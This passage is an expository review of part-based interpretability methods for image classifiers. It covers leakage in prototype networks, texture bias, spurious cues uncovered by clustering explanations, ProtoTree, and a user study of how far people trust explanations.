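A filter's response at the head may partly depend on the torso. Suppose a head filter has a response of 0.8 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 1.6 to the score. If the response falls to 0.6 when the torso is covered, 0.4 of that contribution depended on the torso. The tree still counts all 1.6 as the head's contribution. The filter loss and the masks do not prevent this because they only control where the filter responds, and pixels outside the head can still affect how strongly it responds.

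Researchers have studied this problem, often called leakage, mostly in networks like ProtoPNet. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that such networks draw a small box around a bird's head although, in most of the architectures used, each response can depend on the entire image. Even the smallest receptive fields, those of VGG-19, covered about 70% of the image. These are theoretical limits. The regions that strongly influence a response are much smaller, so a head filter probably picks up more from the neck than from the tail.

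In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested for leakage directly in convolutional networks. They left the region that the network had marked as its match unchanged, and used an algorithm to find small changes to the pixels outside it that would weaken the match as much as possible. In one of their examples, the response fell by 75%.

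The algorithm searches for the most damaging changes, so this result shows that a response can depend heavily on pixels outside the marked region, but not that it usually does. As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues propose showing the network each training image twice, once whole and once with only the marked region visible, and penalising differences between the two response maps. Zhang and colleagues' training method does not include this penalty.

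*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage in vision transformers by training simple classifiers to predict attributes such as beak shape or wing colour from the features of a single part. Without leakage, features from the correct part should predict an attribute much better than features from other parts. In DINOv3, a large pretrained transformer, the advantage on bird photographs was only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

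The small advantage could arise because bird species with a certain wing colour may also tend to have a certain beak. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the test with each part processed alone, and the advantage rose to 0.070. On photographs of faces, where attributes such as a hat and a smile are less closely related, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. The effect varied between models, and in one the advantage on birds rose only from 0.033 to 0.040. The test measures what information the features contain, but a network may carry information about the wing in its head features without using it to choose a species.

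### Computing the evidence from isolated parts

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) tested whether classifiers with built-in part-based explanations rely on such leakage. All the classifiers in the study are vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and use attention layers to let each patch receive information from all the others. To isolate a part, the researchers passed only that part's patches through the network.

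They first did this without changing the trained classifiers, then retrained the last layers on isolated parts. For the 200 species of CUB200-2011, the accuracies were:

| Classifier | Ordinary | Parts isolated | Retrained on isolated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, transformer version | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| SOP, which already separates its regions | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

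The middle column overstates the problem because an isolated part is an unfamiliar input, much like a bird with a grey square. After training on isolated parts, PDiscoFormer recovers nearly all its accuracy, and on photographs of aircraft and cars it becomes more accurate than it was originally. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT remain far below their original accuracy, so the regions they show to users do not seem to contain enough information to reach it.

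Two further measures look at the evidence itself. For part $n$, let $E_n$ be the evidence that the classifier reports in the full image, $A_n$ the evidence when only that part is left, and $R_n$ the evidence when only that part is missing. Then

$$\text{share changed} = \frac{\sum_n |A_n - E_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}, \qquad \text{share retained} = \frac{\sum_n |R_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}$$

The first measure is the share of a part's evidence that changes when the rest of the bird is removed, and the second is the share that remains when the part itself is removed. For example, a classifier might assign the head evidence of 2.0 in the original photograph, 1.5 when only the head is visible and 1.6 when only the head is missing. For the head, the first measure would then be 25% and the second 80%, which means the classifier would still assign the head most of its original evidence in a photograph that no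 longer shows it.

Real classifiers came close to this example. Excluding SOP, the existing classifiers ranged from 8% to 52% on the first measure and from 62% to 108% on the second, depending on the classifier and on whether a plain colour, blur or noise replaced the missing pixels.

Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier called IsoPartFormer, which avoids leakage by design. It divides each object into up to six parts without using annotations, then processes the parts individually and in up to 15 pairs. The score is the exact sum of the terms for parts and pairs. The pair terms account for evidence that depends on two parts together. If a beak is informative only with a certain wing, for example, the credit goes to the pair, and no rule is needed to divide it between the two parts.

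Preventing leakage reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest version of IsoPartFormer identified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted attention. The contributions it reported for each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects of removing that part, while no other classifier in the comparison exceeded 0.34. A high correlation is expected for IsoPartFormer, because removing one part cannot alter the terms for the others. The low correlations for the other classifiers are more informative, since their decisions are also explained as evidence from parts.

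In another test, the researchers replaced one part with the corresponding part from an object of a different class. On the datasets of closely related categories, evidence from the new part supported the new class in 57–80% of cases and the old class in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts hardly changed.

These numbers do not carry over to AlexNet or VGG-16. Transformers mix information from the whole image in every attention layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a neighbourhood that grows gradually with depth. Leakage into a VGG-16 head filter is therefore probably weaker and more local. The same test would be easy to run on a tree, by covering everything except the head and checking whether the head filters keep their responses. IsoPartFormer is also a new classifier, so, like the filter loss, it explains a network built to be explainable. Its parts have no names either,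 so a person still has to decide which one is the head.

### Texture, local shape or a whole head

A filter that depends only on pixels within the head may not detect heads as such. It could respond to the texture of the feathers, to a small detail such as the edge of the beak, or to the eye and beak in their usual arrangement. Removing the head would stop the filter from activating in all three cases.

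In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. They created images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people classified them by shape.

BagNet, published the same year by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, classifies images from local details. One version uses only patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of a standard photograph, and ignores how they are arranged. In the 2024 tests by Hesse and colleagues, it classified 64.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly before fine-tuning, compared with 71.6% for VGG-16. A network can evidently do well on ImageNet without recognising any large part as a whole, but this doesn't mean that VGG-16 works the same way.

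Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the earlier conclusion. They object that the mixed images gave texture an advantage by spreading it over the background as well as the object, and that the texture still contained colours and fragments of outlines. People in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Finally, they argue that a network may prefer texture when two cues conflict but still not need it in ordinary photographs.

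Their own experiment weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape as well, a smoothing filter reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified images from 16 everyday categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images:

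| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

The tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and about 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. ResNet-50 thus performs fairly well when pieces large enough to contain a small head are in the wrong places, but badly when the cuts go through such pieces. This suggests that it relies on structures roughly the size of an object part and depends little on their arrangement. Both findings fit a sum over parts better than they fit an explanation based purely on texture.

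The evidence is indirect, however. Shuffling creates new edges between the tiles, so some of the damage may again come from the images being unfamiliar. Modern training often includes images with missing or rearranged pieces, which could explain part of the improvement in the third row. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter still kept about half of the texture, along with 80% of the shape. They did not test AlexNet or any VGG network in this experiment. The results are also averages over whole images, so they cannot show what any single filter in a network detects.

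The balance of cues also depends on the type of image. In the same study, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial photographs relied more on texture. A tree for such a network would need labels like "brown area" or "ploughed field", because a list of object parts would put its filters in the wrong categories.

The name "head" would be wrong for a filter that responded to feather texture, because it would respond to the same texture on the breast. The filter loss discourages responses to textures that recur across the object, but a distinctive patch of plumage found only on the head could still produce a single peak. If the filter responded to the edge of the beak, "head" would be too broad, and a bird with its beak hidden would seem to have no head. The name would be fully accurate only if the filter responded only when several features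 of the head appeared in their usual arrangement.

### Which conclusions the experiments support

A part matters if removing it changes the score. For the network to use it *as a part*, the evidence must also come from the part's own pixels and depend on more than a texture or detail that happens to be found there. The experiments support these two claims to different degrees:

| Experiment | "This part matters" | "The network uses it as a part" |
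|---|---|---|
| Rendering a bird without one part | Supports it if the score falls; no fall may mean that another part substitutes | Does not test it |
| Blanking out a square of a photograph | Supports it for the square, most clearly after fine-tuning | Does not test it |
| Changing pixels outside the marked region | Does not test it | Counts against it if the response changes |
| Predicting attributes from a part's features | Does not test it | Shows leakage, but not whether the network uses it |
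| Processing each part alone, or swapping it | Supports it if the evidence contributes to the score | Supports the claim about pixels, but does not exclude texture |
| Shuffling tiles or reducing texture | Does not test it for any particular part | Shows which cues matter in general, not what one filter detects |

IsoPartFormer comes closest to meeting both conditions, although its head term might still depend on plumage colour alone. The evidence for the filters in an explanatory tree is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues removed filters rather than parts of photographs. Testing a head filter properly would take three edits to the same photograph: removing the head, removing everything else, and scrambling the head while keeping its colours and texture. A true head filter should stop responding when the head is removed or scrambled, but still respond when only the head remains.

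## What clustered and tree-shaped explanations have helped people find

An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it helps someone find a fault in a classifier that they would otherwise have missed. The clearest examples come from related methods that, like the explanatory tree, cluster explanations across many images.

### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier on the 20 categories of the PASCAL VOC photographs. The Fisher vector classifier, an older technique, turns the edge patterns in different areas of an image into a long list of statistics and classifies the image using a weighted sum of them. The two ranked horse photographs above the rest almost equally well, with average precisions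 of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

Spectral relevance analysis starts with a heat map for each photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces this map by working backwards from the network's score, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

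The method then shrinks every map to a 20 × 20 grid and links it to the maps most like it. To find out how many groups the links form, it computes the eigenvalues of a matrix, which in its simplest form is

$$L = D - W$$

where $W$ holds the strengths of the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's total. Each group with no links to the others adds one eigenvalue of zero. Suppose maps 1 and 2 have a link of strength 1, and so do maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. A weak link of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still points to two groups. A researcher can then look at a few maps from each group instead of thousands.

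The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses formed four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two highlighted a copyright tag near the bottom of the photograph, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing it.

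Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the convolutional network's answer.

The researchers had already spotted the tag in individual heat maps, so this discovery was not due to clustering alone. But clustering did reveal a fault in the convolutional network that they had missed when inspecting heat maps for all 20 categories by hand. The network needed square images, so the software filled the gaps beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Every other way of making the images square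 lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did. The strips were only a supporting cue, since most of the relevance still lay on the aeroplanes.

The heat maps show that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle to recognise horses. The network responded to the horse in mid-jump and to the rider's knees. Comparing accuracy between groups of photographs would have been less reliable, because both classifiers seemed to recognise horses better when there was a hurdle, which suggests that both used it.

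Spectral relevance analysis works best for cues that stay in one place, because the shrunken maps still record position. That is probably why the tag produced two groups instead of one. The rationales in an explanatory tree have one weight per filter and don't record position, so a cue that moved around the image would be less of a problem for them.

### Clustering the contributions of filters

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, also cluster lists of how much each filter in a layer contributed to a category's score, with one list per training image of that category. They model these lists as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and call the centre of each cluster a prototype. A prototype is much like a decision mode, but the method works on ordinary networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-18, without a filter loss. It also has no fixed list of part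 names, so people work out what a filter represents from example images and heat maps.

The method subtracts the prototype's contributions from those of a new photograph. Suppose a typical flamingo gets 0.3 from a filter for red and 0.2 from a filter for water, while a new photograph gets 0.1 and 0.4. The differences are −0.2 and +0.2, so the network relied less on redness and more on water than usual.

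The mixture also gives the likelihood of the photograph's list, which shows how unusual the prediction is. A similar likelihood would help identify images that match none of an explanatory tree's nodes well. For networks trained on CUB200-2011, the likelihood distinguished birds from unrelated pictures with an average score of 98.0, compared with 92.0 for the network's own confidence, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On networks trained on two other datasets, an existing method did slightly better than the likelihood.

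Dreyer and colleagues found that, for ImageNet's "carton" category, the main prototype's most relevant filter responded to a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. A separate cluster of unusual predictions contained cats sitting in cartons, and the network was using features of the cats to raise its "carton" score. They also found mislabelled training photographs, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car".

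The watermark finding has weaker support than the one about the copyright tag. The main paper supports it with heat maps and example images, but does not report removing the watermark from cartons or adding it to other objects. A more general test deleted the filters that ranked as most relevant according to a prototype and measured the effect on the score. For VGG-16, ranking by contributions gave 12.2 and ranking only by the strength of the filters' responses gave 11.9 (higher is better), so using contributions hardly improved the choice of filters to delete.

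Contributions were much better than the strongest responses for sorting images. In groups of eight related animal categories, contributions computed by relevance propagation matched 56.4% of VGG-16's predictions to the correct category's prototype, compared with 27.5% for the strongest responses and 12.5% for guessing. Gradient times response, the explanatory tree's formula, did about as well on VGG-16, at 56.2%. On EfficientNet, a newer convolutional network, it reached only 50.8%, compared with 71.3% for relevance propagation. The tree's formula may therefore be adequate for the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied but a poor choice for later ones.

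### Rules made of part names

Neither of these methods names object parts automatically. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, do so by copying names from a few annotated photographs to many others. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide a photograph into small regions.
2. Find an annotated photograph that looks similar, match each region to a point in it using features from several layers of a network, and copy the part name at that point.
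3. Search for minimal sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the network's original score when everything else is blurred.
4. Replace the regions in each set with their part names to get a rule such as "head, wing and beak".
5. Choose the rule that covers the most photographs, then the one that covers the most of those left, and continue until every photograph has a rule.

For birds and cars, annotators marked parts in 15% of each category's photographs. The researchers checked the copied names on PartImageNet, a collection of 158 categories in which people had already outlined the parts. On average, 84.28% of the regions received the correct name. Accuracy was 95.0% for sports cars and 84.1% for Walker hounds. If errors were independent, all three names in a rule based on three regions would be correct about 60% of the time.

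The final step affects how important each rule seems. Suppose that in a set of ten photographs, "head and wing" is enough in photographs 1 to 7, "head and beak" in 4 to 9, and "tail" in 10. The method picks "head and wing" first and credits it with seven photographs. "Head and beak" then gets credit for only two of its six photographs, because the other four are already covered. A pie chart of these rules would show 70%, 20% and 10%, which are shares of newly covered photographs, not measures of how important the parts are.

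The rules identify which parts are enough to keep the score high, which gradient contributions cannot do. They do not show how many points each part supplied, and Rathore and Tadepalli point out that the same rule may hold for several categories. For example, "head and wing" may be enough for the network to recognise a bee-eater, but most other birds have a head and wings too.

The researchers also tried rules about position, such as "head above body". On birds and cars, these covered more photographs than the plain part rules did, but on ImageNet they covered fewer. The researchers left out relations involving the background because they considered them uninformative, and this reduced the coverage. But someone checking a classifier may need to see those relations.

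### Evidence outside the parts

Suppose a convolutional network recognised horses by a copyright tag at the bottom of the photograph, and researchers built a tree of part contributions for it. The filter that detects the tag would probably be named after the nearest part, a leg, so the pie chart of contributions would wrongly attribute the network's decision to the horse's legs.

The tree might not separate the tagged photographs from the others either. Let $t$ be the response of the tag filter and $h$ that of a horse filter, and let the score be

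$$y = 2t + h$$

A tagged photograph with responses (1, 1) and an untagged one with responses (0, 3) both score 3. They also have the same gradient, (2, 1), and therefore identical rationales. Their contributions are (2, 1) and (0, 3), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.45. A method that clusters contributions, like that of Dreyer and colleagues, could tell the photographs apart, but one that compares rationales could not. The tree's merging rule also uses the responses, but the shared weights fit both photographs perfectly here, so the rule does little to keep them apart.

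The experiments with the tree could not have revealed such a fault, because Zhang and colleagues cropped each photograph to a single animal, which would usually remove a tag in the corner. Cropping is a sensible way to keep a network from learning the tag, but it means the experiments don't show whether a tree would expose a network that had learned it.

One remedy is to give evidence outside the parts its own place in the explanation. Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patches*, do this in a new classifier. The network assigns each location in its feature maps to one of several parts or to an extra region for background and anything else left over. It then calculates the scores as

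$$o = W_1^{T} z + W_2^{T} g + b$$

where $z$ measures how closely the parts resemble typical examples, $g$ describes the leftover region, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The term $W_2^{T} g$ shows how much of a score came from outside the parts. A large value would not identify a copyright tag, but it would tell someone to look for one.

The explanatory tree clusters only images that belong to the category, but this can still explain false alarms that share a cue with those images. For example, Dreyer and colleagues found that a network had mistaken an unrelated blurred picture for a Windsor tie. Many training photographs of ties had a low resolution, so the tie prototype included a filter that responds to blur, which could explain the mistake. Clustering the ties would not have revealed this cause if none of them had been blurred.

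In *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Lam, Chu and colleagues group images by the network's answer instead of the correct label. They start with one photograph and collect flat pieces of the network's decision boundary, where its two highest scores are equal. They then choose pieces that together enclose the photograph and as many others as possible, while keeping out images that receive a different answer. A toy kite that the network classifies as a bird can therefore join a group of birds, where someone browsing might notice it. The method needs no part annotations or changes to the network. Lam and colleagues criticise earlier decision-tree methods for requiring heavily customised networks.

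### Trees that do the classifying

Researchers can build a tree into the classifier instead of using one to explain a network. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) describes ProtoTree, which keeps the convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 network and replaces the layers after them with a decision tree. Each decision node holds a prototype, a small piece of a training photograph, such as a red breast or a black wing.

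At each node, ProtoTree finds the place in the new image that most resembles the prototype. If $z$ lists the features at that place and $p$ those of the prototype, the weight of the "present" branch is

$$\exp(-\|z - p\|)$$

and the "absent" branch gets the rest. A distance of 0.22, for example, gives weights of about 0.80 and 0.20. If the next node on the "present" side splits its share evenly, each leaf below it gets 0.40. Each leaf holds a set of category probabilities, and the prediction is their weighted average. Sending every image down both branches makes the tree trainable by the usual gradient methods. After training, a user can follow only the path to the leaf with the largest weight, which gives the same answer as the whole tree for 99.9% of test images.

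On the 200 bird species of CUB200-2011, ProtoTree was 82.2% accurate with about 200 prototypes, and its average path had 8.3 decisions. ProtoPNet, an earlier classifier based on stored image regions, was 79.2% accurate with 2,000 prototypes. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised the accuracy to 87.2%, close to that of ordinary networks, but left a reader with about 1,000 prototypes to look at.

ProtoTree's nodes revealed that it sometimes classified birds by their background. One node used a green leaf to distinguish a Gray Catbird from a Black Tern, because the training photographs usually showed the tern against sky or water. Another path used a patch of sky as evidence for a White-breasted Nuthatch. ProtoTree can show these patches because it does not depend on part names. Nauta and colleagues found prototypes near the root harder to interpret, probably because a single image patch has to split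 a large, varied set of birds in two.

### When one wrong part sends a vehicle down the wrong branch

Errors accumulate over a decision tree's successive decisions. If each of eight decisions were correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be correct only 92% of the time. Caduff, Zahn and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness* when sorting vehicles into 19 categories, such as car, bus and several kinds of truck, for traffic monitoring.

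In the first version, a neural network located 16 kinds of part, including wheels, cabins and types of load. A decision tree then chose the vehicle's category from those parts and from measurements such as the distance between the axles. This version was 98.5% accurate, compared with 98.3% for an ordinary convolutional network. But a single false detection could send a vehicle down the wrong branch, and the rest of the tree could not correct the mistake.

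The second version replaces the tree with a weighted sum. For each combination of part and category, it calculates a score from the detector's confidence and how close the part is to its expected position on that type of vehicle, so a wheel near the roof counts for very little. The classifier multiplies the 69 scores by learned weights and adds them up for each category, so strong evidence from other parts can outweigh one mistake.

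To simulate false detections, Caduff and colleagues lowered the confidence that the detector needed to report a part. In the last column of the table, they also raised the confidence of doubtful detections to 0.5, so that the weighted sum could not simply discount them:

| Confidence required | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, doubtful parts raised to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
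| 0.1 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 92.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

The weighted sum is clearly more robust, but the experiment does not show that sums are always better than trees. The second version also had information about where the parts were, which the tree mostly lacked. A tree with the same information, or one that follows both branches as ProtoTree does in training, might have performed better.

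An explanatory tree also describes a network's score as a sum of evidence from parts. In the vehicle classifier, however, the sum produces the answer, so nobody has to check whether it agrees with the network. The sum can also help diagnose errors. When the system mistook one kind of articulated truck for another, the researchers traced the mistake to the part detector, which had taken a tall, open trough for a box-shaped load.

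### Explaining a network or replacing it

These results make a good case for building the explanation's structure into the model. The explanatory tree's general modes matched VGG-16's filter contributions poorly. In ProtoTree and the vehicle classifier, the explanation is the actual procedure that follows part detection, and both models lost little or no accuracy compared with the other networks in their studies.

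The usual reply is that a part-based classifier explains only its own decisions. If a road authority already uses a convolutional network, a new part-based classifier cannot show why that network misclassified a particular truck, even if the two agree on nearly every other vehicle. Wan and colleagues similarly distinguish passive methods, which leave the model unchanged, from active ones, which make interpretability part of its design.

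I think this reply is right for someone who has to investigate an existing network, but it gives the explanatory tree little advantage. The tree explains a retrained network, not the original, so it has the main drawback of an active method without the exactness. The reply doesn't apply to someone who can still choose a classifier, for whom a built-in structure is usually better.

ProtoTree's tree shows exactly how the model gets from object parts to a decision, but not how it recognizes the parts. An ordinary convolutional network still determines which image patches resemble a red breast, for example, and its features may depend on pixels elsewhere in the image. Nauta and colleagues also found that people could not always see why the model rated two patches as similar.

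### Whether people can use the explanations

Researchers with time to study a model have used these methods to find real faults. Ordinary users instead have to decide whether to believe a particular prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, in 19 studies of 50 people each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The studies covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

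In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct one. The researchers mainly used bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations instead of their knowledge of birds.

ProtoTree needed a simpler version of the distinction task. Its full tree had 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Participants therefore saw the model's decisions up to the last two levels and made the final two themselves, by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. The results for birds were:

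| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Participants shown ProtoTree's explanations believed correct predictions only about 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the smallest gap of any method. With ProtoPNet, the gap was almost 20 points.

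The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. Grad-CAM does best there, but when the model was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM picked the correct answer only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its heat maps could help people recognise the model's correct answers, but could not help them overrule its wrong ones, as a safeguard would have to.

The poor results for ProtoTree are more likely due to differences between participants' judgments of similarity and the model's than to confusion about decision trees. Such differences make a tree hard to follow because the reader can't tell what each node tests. Participants' ratings of how similar a prototype was to part of the photograph had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores, but they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly.

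Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. Their design does not fully support this, because no group judged predictions without an explanation. People may tend to assume that a computer is right even without an explanation. The results do show that the explanations did not correct that tendency.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. It also objects that HIVE hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by category, which is not how many of these models classify an image. The objection to ratings weakens the similarity result more than the distinction result, because participants in the distinction task only had to choose an answer.

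Participants also valued explanations more than the results justify. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses, where believing a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

HIVE left out methods that explain a trained network's overall behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues report no user study of their tree. Researchers could test the tree by showing participants a photograph with its part contributions and asking which of two parts would affect the network's decision more if removed. They could find the correct answer by removing each part in turn, and a control group could answer without seeing the contributions. Such a test need not be expensive, since one HIVE study of Grad-CAM with 50 participants cost $70.
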